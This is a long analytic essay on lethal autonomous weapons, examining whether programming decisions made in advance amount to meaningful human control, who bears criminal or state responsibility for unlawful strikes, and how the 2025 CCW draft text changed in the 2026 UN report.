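The legal scholar Tim McFarland defended advance decisions in a 2018 post on a blog that the ICRC runs, though its posts do not state ICRC policy. He argues that software consists of instructions people wrote and follows a decision process people defined. In his view, an army that uses an autonomous weapon replaces a human decision made "live" with one that people specified earlier. It does not hand the decision to the weapon, because an inanimate object cannot decide anything. He concludes that autonomous control is a form of human control, even when nobody is watching.

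McFarland accepts that the human decision may change in character, with users making "broader, more policy-like decisions" and relying on software to apply them to individual targets. That describes the officer at 05:00 quite well. It is also what critics object to, since a policy on launchers is not obviously a decision about three particular soldiers. McFarland says that if arguments from dignity are persuasive, they could support a minimum level of human involvement, as a requirement separate from control.

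In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard (2017) argues that a weapon's apparent choices are really those of the people who made and used it, unless the weapon is itself a moral agent. In that case, it bears responsibility for what it does, and people might wrong it by reprogramming it or making it fight their wars. In his journal article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he calls it incoherent to hold that a weapon makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. He adds that a set of decision procedures has the same moral standing whether it runs as software or in "an office building full of workers".

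This rules out the idea that the munition decided to kill the crew. It does not show that a person did, because people may have set up a process in which nobody made a decision about these soldiers. Robillard's office also differs from software because a clerk who applies a benefits rule can notice an odd claim and take it to a manager, even if nobody foresaw that kind of oddness. An office whose clerks never did this would be much like software, but people complain about such offices for that reason.

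Wood (2026) argues that a weapon can be under its user's control even if nobody can recall it. He contrasts "will-extending" systems, which carry out people's intentions, with "will-offloading" ones, which replace them. In his view, control depends on people setting the rules the weapon follows. The more tightly they limit where, when and what it can attack, the more it acts as an extension of their will.

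In one of Wood's examples, he has a smart thermostat that he can adjust only in the morning. When he wears a thick sweater, it cools the office to keep him comfortable, but a visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes the cold dangerous. Wood says the thermostat was under his control throughout, and that he failed his colleague, perhaps by forgetting about him. This seems right, but it means that someone can control a system without ever considering the person it harms. Critics of advance decisions are mostly concerned about this lack of consideration.

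### Directives written in advance

Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes a way for people to deliberate more beforehand. Her model is the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding if they can no longer speak for themselves. An "advance control directive" would do something similar for weapons that act too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that people stop paying attention.

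Before an operation, a commander would work through scenarios with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. Simulations would slow down a split-second engagement, or speed up a long undersea patrol, so that people could think about each choice. The commander would then sign a document setting out the permitted missions and conditions, the risks the commander accepts, who is responsible for what, and what the weapon must record.

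Devitt also borrows medicine's tests for a valid directive. A patient's directive carries more weight if she understood her options and discussed them with doctors over time than if she had one casual conversation. Likewise, a commander who received only part of the relevant information cannot properly authorise a weapon's later actions. An officer who loaded a standard target profile five minutes before launch without reading its limits would fail this test. Devitt claims that any justified use of an autonomous weapon should have a directive that explains the justification, not that a directive makes a strike acceptable.

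The analogy is flawed because a patient's directive applies to herself and gets its authority from her consent, while a commander's decision applies to the launcher's crew, who have not consented to it. Devitt concedes that commanders may face little physical danger, but replies that they still risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. Those risks may make commanders careful, but they don't replace the crew's consent.

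However, a gunner who looks at the crew and fires does not have their consent either, so the lack of consent distinguishes war from medicine but not advance decisions from those made at the time of firing.

A more damaging difference is that a doctor or relative reads a patient's directive at the bedside and considers what she wanted and what has happened to her. People therefore exercise judgement both when she writes the directive and when they apply it. Nobody exercises that second judgement for the munition at 05:41 if the link is down. Even with human readers, Devitt reports, a wealth of evidence shows that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and it is hard to discuss every possibility. She answers that armies can restrict a weapon to functions people can plan for.

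### The official who decides every case beforehand

*The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (Lieblich and Benvenisti, 2016) applies a rule from administrative law to killing in war. Under this rule, an official with the power to decide cases may not fix the outcome beforehand and then refuse to consider the case at hand. Lieblich presented the argument to a UN meeting of experts in Geneva in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (2016).

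Lieblich says most modern wars pit a state against an armed group, often in a place where no government can protect the inhabitants. The attacking state then holds power over individuals much as an administration does, so it owes them some of the same duties. He reads the duty of "constant care" in Article 57(1) as requiring attackers to keep exercising discretion until they fire. He justifies such a duty on the grounds that it shows respect for the individual and that people in a complex world cannot keep making good decisions without adjusting them. On his reading, an autonomous weapon breaches the duty because its programming binds the state's discretion in advance.

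Lieblich anticipates the reply that the programmers exercised discretion. He argues that this only restates the problem, because nobody exercises discretion when the case arises. He thinks relying on the commander's discretion also fails. A commander who cannot predict what the weapon will do has not exercised discretion over it, and a weapon that a commander can predict exactly is too simple to meet the law's complex standards. He adds that programming the weapon to hold fire in complex situations does not help, because recognising complexity itself requires discretion.

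The dilemma is too quick, because even a simple weapon can comply with the law where only enemy warships are within its reach.

The English case that Lieblich cites, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, also leaves more room for advance decisions than his argument suggests. The ministry refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, and the company had spent millions of pounds on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords let the ministry keep its rule, provided it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By that standard, the officer may have a policy on launchers as long as someone can still learn of an unusual case and act on it. A munition with a working link and a short delay before its dive might meet this test, but one that nobody can contact would not.

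The comparison between war and administration also fits some wars better than others. It fits a drone strike in a territory whose government has collapsed, but it fits the war between Russia and Ukraine much less well because neither army governs the soldiers it is fighting. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes broad use of increasingly autonomous systems in that war.

Lieblich also asks whether states would let machines make such decisions about their own citizens. He cites a 1995 European directive that gave people a right not to face legally significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It seems odd to guarantee someone a human decision about a loan but not about being killed, though armies don't give enemy soldiers a hearing before shooting at them.

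### The freedom not to fire

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, assume that machines can follow the law of war at least as well as people. They worry that machines would use all the force the law allows. The law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to, and sometimes they hold back. The philosopher Michael Walzer retells George Orwell's story of seeing an enemy soldier in Spain running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers, even though no rule of war protected the man.

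The things that move people to mercy are hard to list in advance. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier partly because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran. An engineer could program a weapon to spare soldiers who are doing this, but probably wouldn't think to without having read Orwell's account.

Leveringhaus (2018), in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?*, accepts much of McFarland's account, since he thinks these weapons carry out targeting decisions that their programmers made. He still finds the weapons morally troubling because they lack "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target" (quoted in Shany and Shereshevsky).

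Shany and Shereshevsky want to preserve the possibility that someone will decline to fire for any reason, even a whim. They care more about this possibility than about compassion, because anyone who praises soldiers' feelings must also account for their anger and cruelty. They connect it with dignity, which in their view includes the sense that human choices can still affect whether one lives or dies.

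But basing the argument on choice instead of compassion does not remove the difficulty, because a soldier who is free to spare a lawful target on a whim can also shoot a prisoner on one. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that their argument could give way if autonomous weapons dramatically reduced suffering. It would also weaken if engineers could program restraint, although that mercy would still be decided in advance. The officer could have chosen not to launch at 05:00, but had no information about the crew that might have prompted mercy.

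The strongest dignity claims come from Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful executions, whom Shany and Shereshevsky quote. He wrote that a person facing an autonomous weapon "is reduced to being an object that has to be destroyed", and cannot even hope that the enemy's humanity will play a role. He based a requirement of human control on the right to life, which he read as including a right to a dignified life.

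The UN Human Rights Committee adopted this reading of the right in a general comment in 2019, when Heyns and Shany were both members. It added that states should not develop and use autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement until their use has been shown to conform with the right to life and other international law.

If human rights law and IHL conflict in wartime, the more specific law normally prevails, and for targeting that is usually IHL. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that the two do not conflict here. They say IHL does not address the dignity of people whom machines target, just as it hardly addresses data privacy, so human rights law can fill the gap. Lawyers such as Jensen, who reads Article 57 as not requiring human judgement, could reply that there is no gap and that IHL permits these weapons.

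Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge the weaknesses of their legal case. Human rights law has almost never governed targeting in combat, the committee left the hard questions open, and other considerations can outweigh the right to life. They would prefer states to write new rules. Their argument therefore supports a new treaty better than it shows that the law already requires human control.

### Different roles for different weapons

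Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, want people to fill three roles. They must prevent breaches of IHL, ensure that someone is accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. How closely they must be involved depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. The scheme has five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

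| Level | Who does what | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | For targets that people identified during planning, or in simple surroundings where a person confirms that no civilians are present |
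| 4 | A program selects and attacks while a person supervises and can stop it | For defending occupied sites and vehicles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | Never |

States would have to agree on every exception to the default. The munition over the road would not qualify for an exception, because it loiters in search of targets that nobody has identified, and civilians live nearby, so the officer would have to choose the launcher from a picture. Even over an empty desert, someone would have to approve each strike, so an army could not use the munition where the enemy was jamming its link.

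This scheme avoids applying the same rule to a ship's gun and a drone over a town. Amoroso and Tamburrini would let the Phalanx and Iron Dome operate under a human veto. But a supervisor with a few seconds to press a stop button is hardly a moral agent deciding to kill. That matters little when the target is a missile with nobody aboard. However, the exception depends on what the system defends rather than what it shoots at, so it could also cover a system that fires on a crewed aircraft.

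### Four hard cases

An artillery battery might shell a map square where a scout saw an enemy company ten minutes earlier, even though the gunners cannot see anyone. If this is acceptable, defenders of advance judgement can ask why using an autonomous weapon is not. Lieblich answers that circumstances are very unlikely to change between a shell's firing and its impact, and that shells, unlike autonomous weapons, do not appear to exercise discretion.

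That deals with outdated information but not with dignity, because the soldiers in the map square are as anonymous to the gunners as the launcher's crew are to the officer. Requiring an attacker to consider each victim as an individual would condemn much of ordinary warfare. It is more plausible to require a recent judgement that enemy soldiers are at a particular place. The officer's judgement does not meet that requirement, because it was 41 minutes old and covered ten kilometres of road.

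Minefields are a harder case for Lieblich, who accepts the consequence and suggests that mines may be indiscriminate precisely because they bind discretion. He adds that a sensible commander knows a mine is crude and limits its use, but may trust a sophisticated weapon too much. Wood thinks laying anti-tank mines is clearly not inherently wrong, and that the same is true of using autonomous weapons with proper precautions. Both can explain the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, Lieblich by the lack of discretion and Wood by the harm to civilians. The law's continued acceptance of anti-vehicle mines favours Wood, because these mines allow no more discretion over killing a lorry driver than anti-personnel mines allow over killing someone on foot.

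A sniper might be ordered to shoot any enemy soldier who crosses a certain bridge before noon. A superior has fixed the target class, area and period, much as the officer did for the munition. If the sniper shoots everyone without a thought, the victims receive no more consideration than if software had controlled the weapon. For Shany and Shereshevsky, it still matters that the sniper could have held fire. Lieblich's duty is more demanding because it requires people to use their discretion as well as have it. His version seems stronger here because the sniper's ability to show mercy did little for the victims if it went unused, although the sniper might still hesitate over the next person on the bridge.

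Requiring someone to consider each target of a missile-defence gun could get a ship's crew killed, and the missile has no occupants to consider. Critics can consistently accept the gun if they object to killing people without considering them, rather than to any selection of targets by machines. For the same reason, the gun's acceptability is little reason to accept the munition, whose targets have crews. The gun becomes a hard case only if it might mistake an aircraft for a missile.

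### What attackers owe, and to whom

Much of the disagreement is about whether attackers must reach lawful outcomes or consider each case. McFarland and Wood ask whether people have set up the weapon so that its results comply with the law and their intentions. Lieblich, Heyns, and Shany and Shereshevsky think attackers owe something more, even when the result is lawful.

A calculation with invented figures shows that the outcomes themselves depend on whose lives count. Suppose that human soldiers get 1,000 chances to attack a lawful target, each a single enemy soldier. They hold fire 20 times out of pity or doubt, and wrongly kill ten civilians. Autonomous munitions given the same chances attack every target and wrongly kill six civilians. The total numbers of deaths are

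980 + 10 = 990 for the soldiers, and

1,000 + 6 = 1,006 for the munitions.

Someone who counts only civilian deaths should prefer the munitions, while someone who counts every life equally should prefer the soldiers, leaving aside whatever the 20 spared enemies do next. This argument for human restraint does not rely on dignity, but it requires giving some weight to the lives of people whom the law permits soldiers to kill.

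If the soldiers had wrongly killed 60 civilians instead of ten, a strict duty to consider each case would be very hard to defend, because 54 more civilians would die for the sake of a better decision process. Lieblich raises a similar objection to dignity arguments. His own argument is less vulnerable to this objection because he also expects discretion to produce better decisions in the long run. Since his argument rests partly on that prediction, evidence that autonomous weapons do better over many operations would weaken it.

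The duty might also be owed only to civilians. Lawyers have traditionally read the law as making enemy soldiers lawful targets simply because they are soldiers. Lieblich acknowledges that, on this reading, an attacker may have nothing to consider before killing them. He replies that the usual moral justification for attacking soldiers is that they pose a threat, and a particular soldier may not. Some scholars go further and argue that attackers must capture enemies when they can. Lieblich concedes that this may not yet be the law.

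Existing law protects enemy soldiers from attack mainly once they surrender or are helpless, but it requires attackers to weigh the harm to nearby civilians. The case against relying on advance judgement is therefore strongest when the launcher is beside the houses. In open country, the officer's decision covers the launcher's crew as members of a class, and the law requires little more as long as they are fighting. But if one of them climbs out with his hands up while the radar is still transmitting, the launcher still fits the profile, and the munition will strike unless someone is watching and can stop it.

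## Who is responsible when a decision made in advance leads to an unlawful killing?

Suppose the officer sends the cheaper munition, which recognises launchers only by their outline, to search the busy road for three hours in thick fog. In fog this munition mistakes 5 per cent of civilian vehicles for launchers, and its manual contains a warning against using it in such weather. After half an hour it strikes a minibus and kills five civilians. Nobody wanted this, but the strike is unlawful because the officer could have waited for the fog to lift or used the better munition, and so failed to take feasible precautions.

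A breach of this kind makes the officer's state responsible, but a court can punish a person only if the breach is also a crime. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) point out in the SIPRI report *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. At most, it can help to prove that a commander meant to attack civilians. There is little case law. Marta Bo (2025) notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI targeting.

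### What the accused must have known or wanted

Under Article 85(3) of Additional Protocol I, attacking civilians is a war crime if the attack is "wilful" and causes death or serious injury. According to the ICRC's commentary, "wilfully" includes recklessness, where a person is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. It excludes ordinary negligence, where the person never thinks about the result. The Yugoslavia tribunal read the word the same way, though some lawyers still dispute this interpretation.

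The International Criminal Court (ICC) applies a narrower test. Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires intent and knowledge. The accused must mean to cause a consequence or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Many scholars conclude that this excludes recklessness. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the court confirmed this reading in the Katanga case. But under the statute, the crime of attacking civilians must be committed "intentionally", and lawyers disagree about whether that word has a wider meaning than Article 30.

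The figures for the busy road show how much depends on the test. The table assumes that no launcher appears first.

| What the officer thought at launch | "Wilfully" under Additional Protocol I | Intent and knowledge under the Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to hit civilians | Yes | Yes |
| Knew the error rate in fog, and so a 99.8% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle | Yes | Probably |
| Knew only the average error rate, and accepted a 45% chance | Probably | Doubtful |
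| Never read the manual or thought about the risk | No | No |

### The officer who launched the munition

The officer who knew the error rate in fog is the easiest to convict. With 40 civilian vehicles an hour, the munition would on average hit one within 30 minutes. Bo and colleagues think that both treaties cover a user who is practically certain that an attack will kill civilians, even if that is not the user's aim. On that reading, it would be no defence that the officer was attacking launchers and merely expected mistakes.

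An officer who never opened the manual has probably committed no war crime, even if the launch and the deaths are the same as in the case of an officer who had read it. This gives users little incentive to learn about their weapons. National law can partly correct this. Bo and colleagues report that some states punish certain war crimes even when they are committed negligently, and others impose disciplinary penalties. Soldiers are normally immune from prosecution for ordinary crimes such as killing, but only if they follow IHL, so this immunity might not protect the officer.

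Experts also disagree about how much a user must know about a weapon. Some think users need to understand how it reaches its results, while others think it is enough to know what effects it will have in the planned attack. Users may generally assume that the people who built and tested a weapon did so in good faith. This assumption helps an officer whose manual did not cover fog, but not one who ignored a warning.

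Even a test that included recklessness would miss many cases. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo examines the crime of attacking civilians when people use semi-autonomous weapons or AI advice on targets. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, she finds that in most such situations the users would not meet even lower standards such as recklessness. Automation changes what people notice, and they cannot consciously accept a risk they have not noticed.

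### The operator who was watching

Suppose an operator at headquarters had a working video link and ten seconds to stop the strike, but did not stop it. Because the operator did not launch the strike, a prosecutor would have to show that failing to stop an unlawful attack can count as committing it.

Article 86 of Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when under a duty to do so. Some national laws therefore allow charges based on omissions. The ICC is a less promising venue, because the states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) adds that liability for omissions seems to be limited to crimes defined by a result, such as death. The crime in Additional Protocol I is defined by a result,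 but the Rome Statute punishes the act of directing an attack at civilians, whether or not anyone dies.

The operator must also have understood what was happening. An operator who recognised a minibus and let the munition dive could be guilty under a national law of this kind, but one who saw a grey blur labelled "launcher" probably could not.

In practice, the last person in the chain may take most of the blame. Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) describes the case of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Accident investigators found failings by both the company and the safety driver, who was allegedly watching television on a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver and dropped their investigation of Uber. Bo also cites studies of aviation accidents in which responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over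 more of the flying.

### The engineers and the official who approved the weapon

An engineer who secretly trained the munition to attack minibuses would have the necessary intent. It is much more likely that the engineers trained it on images from clear nights, saw poor results in fog and delivered it anyway. In that case, a prosecutor would face three obstacles.

The first is timing. A war crime has to take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it, but the engineers may have finished their work in peacetime. Bo argues that programmers' control can continue after they write the code, because their decisions take effect when the weapon acts. This argument seems weak for an engineer who left the company before the war and could no longer change anything. Her other point, that programmers may write or update software during a war, is stronger. The engineer who updates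 a weapon for every brigade each week would meet the timing requirement, even if that work does not amount to planning an attack.

The engineers also knew nothing about the victims. That alone does not clear them, since a person who bombs a market can be guilty without knowing who is shopping there. But engineers who do not know where or when anyone will use the munition can hardly be aware that civilians *will* die. Bo would hold programmers responsible for risks they could understand and foresee. If the engineers knew about the errors in fog and that the army would search roads in all weathers, they could foresee that the munition would eventually hit someone. That is still only knowledge of a risk, which supports a charge of recklessness at most. Bo warns that excluding recklessness would rule out programmers' criminal responsibility in most of the cases likely to arise. Negligence is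 not enough for a war crime, although it can be enough to convict the programmer of a self-driving car of homicide.

The third obstacle is the number of people involved. The simplest test of causation is whether the deaths would have happened without the accused's conduct. The engineers, the people who labelled the images, the officer and the officials who bought the munition all meet this test. Bo would narrow the test to foreseeable risks that each person's job required them to prevent. A programmer would not usually answer for someone else's wrong labels, but might answer for the munition's poor performance in fog if checking it was part of the job. Her approach is fair to individuals, but a company could divide the work so finely that checking performance in fog was nobody's job.

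Bo and colleagues think a charge of aiding a war crime fits developers better than a charge of committing one, because a person can aid a crime long before it happens and from far away. But the developers would have to know about the armed conflict and know that their work would assist a war crime. The Rome Statute also requires them to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, whereas these engineers wanted to help the army hit launchers. And if the officer was merely careless, there may have been no war crime to aid.

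The official who reviewed the munition is in much the same position. An official who overlooked the test results was negligent, and one who hid them might have aided a crime, but only if the other conditions were met. The review matters more as evidence against other people. Experts cited by Bo and colleagues expect its conclusions to be included in the weapon's manual, where a warning can show what the user knew. If the official had left out the warning about fog, the officer would have a better defence, and the official would probably still not have committed a war crime.

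### Why command responsibility fits badly

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or repress them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, so prosecutors often use this doctrine when they cannot prove that a commander took part.

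Suppose a colonel commands the brigade. If the officer knowingly launched munitions that would hit civilians, and the colonel let the practice continue, the colonel could be guilty too. But if the officer was only careless, no subordinate committed a crime, so the colonel had no crime to prevent.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) proposes to close this gap by treating the weapon as the subordinate. The paper is about cyber weapons, but its reasoning would also cover the munition. Like a soldier, the munition operates within a system of command, and the colonel can direct, monitor and withdraw it. If during training it had mistaken civilian vehicles for launchers, the colonel should have known that it might do so again. A commander cannot punish a weapon, but can repress its "crimes" by having the defect repaired or taking the weapon out of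 service.

They accept that the commander's control must be real. It might be real for a weapon with narrow limits or live supervision, but they doubt it would be for one that acts too quickly to follow, or for one like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges while cut off from its operators. Their partial answer is that reasonable commanders would not use a weapon unless they could control it or reliably predict what it would do.

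Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that commanders direct and withdraw all kinds of weapons, such as rifles, that nobody considers subordinates. Courts also look at whether a commander can discipline or promote the alleged subordinates, which makes sense only for humans. Her most serious objection is that a subordinate must have committed a crime, which requires a guilty mind, and a machine cannot have one. Buchan and Tsagourias hold that the forbidden act is enough, just as a commander may still be responsible when a soldier has an excuse such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional among soldiers, whereas no weapon is capable of guilt.

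Spadaro has the better reading of the present law. But Buchan and Tsagourias describe sensible duties for commanders, who should learn a weapon's limits, install important updates and withdraw it when it goes wrong. States could make it an offence to neglect these duties without treating a munition as a soldier. The offence would have to exclude weapon behaviour that commanders could not have foreseen because, as Crootof writes in a passage that Spadaro quotes, it would be "unjust" to convict them over actions "that they can neither predict nor punish".

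### The state and the manufacturer

A state is responsible if it breaches an international obligation through conduct that the law attributes to it. Nobody has to prove intent or find a guilty individual. The officer's failure to take feasible precautions is a breach, and the law attributes it to the state because the officer belongs to the armed forces. Omissions count as well, so the state would also be in breach if it had never reviewed the munition.

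The law does not normally treat a private manufacturer's conduct as the state's, but it does if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own. A state may also be responsible if it supplies munitions to another state knowing that the other state will use them to break the law.

The outcome is less clear if no reasonable test would have revealed the problem with fog. Bo and colleagues say it is unsettled which unintended harms amount to a breach, and think states should decide. Investigators may also struggle to establish why the software chose the minibus, although they could learn more from the munition's digital records than from a gunner's memory.

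The victims' families have far fewer options than the army. They usually depend on their own government to bring a claim against the other state, and the ICC tries only people, so it cannot convict the company. The army, however, might be able to sue the manufacturer for hiding the test results. The robotics scholar Peter Asaro says in an article by the Future of Life Institute that the US military could sue a supplier, but that a person "wrongly targeted by a system" has "no real legal recourse".

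Crootof has proposed "war torts" to fill this gap. A tort is a civil wrong for which the person responsible must pay compensation. In a 2016 article, she argued that states should be liable for serious violations of IHL involving autonomous weapons even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She later proposed that states should also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts of war. The families' claim would then not depend on what anyone knew about fog, and the defence ministry would have a financial reason to test for it.

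States would first have to agree to such a system, and a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war. Stop Killer Robots' *Mind the Gap*, which summarises a report on legal obstacles in criminal and civil law, also warns that a successful case might neither deter future harm nor give victims retributive justice. Compensation would still help the families more than a failed prosecution would.

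### Would a human gunner leave the same gap?

The "responsibility gap" is the possibility that an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person had done it deliberately, but for which nobody is criminally responsible. Bo reports the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller's reply that human soldiers already leave such a gap. A soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle in the honest belief that it is a tank commits no war crime. Heller thinks the gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger.

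He is largely right about a single person's state of mind. A gunner who fires at shapes in the fog, knowing that some will almost certainly be civilian cars, is as guilty as the officer who knew the munition's error rate. If both are merely careless, neither has committed a war crime. If a careful gunner mistakes a civilian car for a target because of the fog, nobody is to blame.

The comparison with the gunner fails when several people each know part of the danger. The gunner can see both the fog and how hard it is to recognise anything through it. Suppose instead that the engineers know about the errors in fog but not that the officer is about to launch. The officer knows about the fog but has a manual that does not mention the errors, and the operator sees only a label on a screen. Together they have enough information to know that the munition will almost certainly hit a civilian vehicle,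 but none of them has enough alone. Criminal law does not add their knowledge together, so all of them may be innocent.

Knowledge can also be divided this way in ordinary air strikes. Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, whom Bo quotes, describe analysts who blame commanders for pressing them to lower casualty estimates, and commanders who blame poor intelligence. Bo concludes that the existing responsibility gap calls for reform and does not excuse creating another gap. She also doubts that anyone can measure human and machine errors separately, since people and software increasingly choose targets together.

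Whether the gap grows also depends on how people measure it. Suppose human soldiers wrongly kill ten civilians, and courts can convict someone for two of the deaths. Munitions doing the same job wrongly kill six, and nobody is guilty of any of them. The share of deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible rises from 80 to 100 per cent, but the number falls from eight to six. Civilians are safer with the munitions on these invented figures, but that advantage could disappear if the lack of punishment made armies less careful.

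When knowledge of a danger is divided among several people, the state is still responsible, because it answers for its forces' failures regardless of who knew what. An army can also make individual responsibility easier to establish by deciding in advance who must tell whom about each danger, which is close to what Bo and colleagues recommend. For example, it could require the manufacturer to report error rates for each kind of weather and the officer to sign for them before every launch. An officer who had signed for the 5 per cent figure and still launched into the fog could no longer claim to have been unaware of it.

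## What have states accepted?

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons every year since 2014, and in 2017 they moved the talks to a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the group's reports need consensus, so a single government can block a sentence that all the others support. An agreed text therefore contains only what no government chose to block, which may be much less than most of them believe the law requires.

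### The 2019 principles

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained". *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) treats this commitment as a turning point in the talks. Another principle is that interaction between people and machines may take various forms "at various stages of the life cycle" of a weapon, and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. How much interaction is necessary depends on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

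Both sides can use this principle. Defenders of advance decisions can argue that writing a target profile and choosing a stretch of road are both forms of interaction, and that the principle does not require another at 05:41. Critics can answer that states accepted that interaction may occur at several stages, but did not agree that interaction at any one stage is enough.

The GGE's 2019 report gives the critics some support. The American delegation recalled two of its conclusions in September 2026, according to the automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The first was that people must apply the targeting rules through a responsible chain of command, and the second was that the law may require them to intervene in a weapon's operation where feasible. These conclusions are not binding, but later drafts built on them.

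### From the 2025 draft to the 2026 report

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks. By September 2025, 42 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group's December 2025 draft was already fairly detailed on human control.

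The group officially adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, but the chair stopped the clock that evening and the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the result "significantly watered down" and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. The table compares the draft with descriptions of the final report by Human Rights Watch, the chair and Türkiye.

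| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| The law that applies | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Changes during a mission | The system may not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | A similar clause, which Türkiye reads as allowing functions within parameters that a person has already authorised |
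| Knowledge of the weapon | States should ensure that people understand its capabilities, limitations and effects | People must be able to understand its use and anticipated effects |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | No reference to design and development |
| Manufacture and transfer | States shall refrain from making, acquiring or transferring systems that cannot comply with IHL | No such clause |

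The chair himself removed the clause on manufacture and transfer. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained on 3 September that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, and that "should" might weaken duties states already have. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal.

The change to the applicable law may be smaller than it looks. Human Rights Watch says only IHL is left. But the United States suggested the phrase "applicable in armed conflict", and Norway thought it would still cover human rights law to the extent that human rights law applies in war. Anyone who bases a duty of human control on the right to life will prefer Norway's reading.

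Human Rights Watch also criticises the removal of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These words were added during 2026 and removed by the end, so on this point the report is no weaker than the December draft, which did not contain them. Britain pointed out on 2 September, according to the United Nations transcript, that predictable, explainable and traceable have no distinct legal meaning. Australia, France and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately". That would have been better than deletion, because an officer on an unfamiliar road needs to know how far to trust the weapon.

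The new wording on knowledge could matter more in practice. The chair said it is difficult to ensure that people understand a weapon, so the standard in the text is now that they *can* understand it. An army could meet that standard by issuing a clear manual, even if its officers never read it.

The report dropped design and development, so it now places fewer expectations on the people who make decisions at the programming stage, even though many states want those decisions to count as human control. Legal reviews remain, and Türkiye counts them among the provisions that contain "must", although it adds that each state conducts them according to its own obligations. A review can catch a bad target profile, but only after someone has designed it.

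### Which pre-programmed weapons the report covers

The December draft included weapons for which a person had set the parameters of the target. The final report keeps that idea but distinguishes it from a choice of particular targets. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair recorded his understanding of what delegations meant before the group adopted the definition. On his understanding, a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified, such as a particular enemy formation. If people set only a class of targets and the system determines which members to strike, the system still falls within the definition.

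This distinction resembles the one between programming a known target and programming a class of targets. The munition over the road counts as autonomous because the officer chose a type of launcher and left the rest to the software. If a scout had reported three launchers parked in a quarry and the officer had sent a munition to hit those three, the weapon would apparently not count as autonomous for that attack.

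Sari raises a different problem in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The report describes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. In a military network, one drone may find a target, a distant computer may check it and a second drone may strike, and all three can change from one attack to the next. Nobody can be sure in advance which components make up the weapon, so it is unclear whose programming a reviewer has to examine.

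### Can control be indirect?

Delegations bargained hardest over one paragraph on the human role. The version debated on 1 September allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with IHL.

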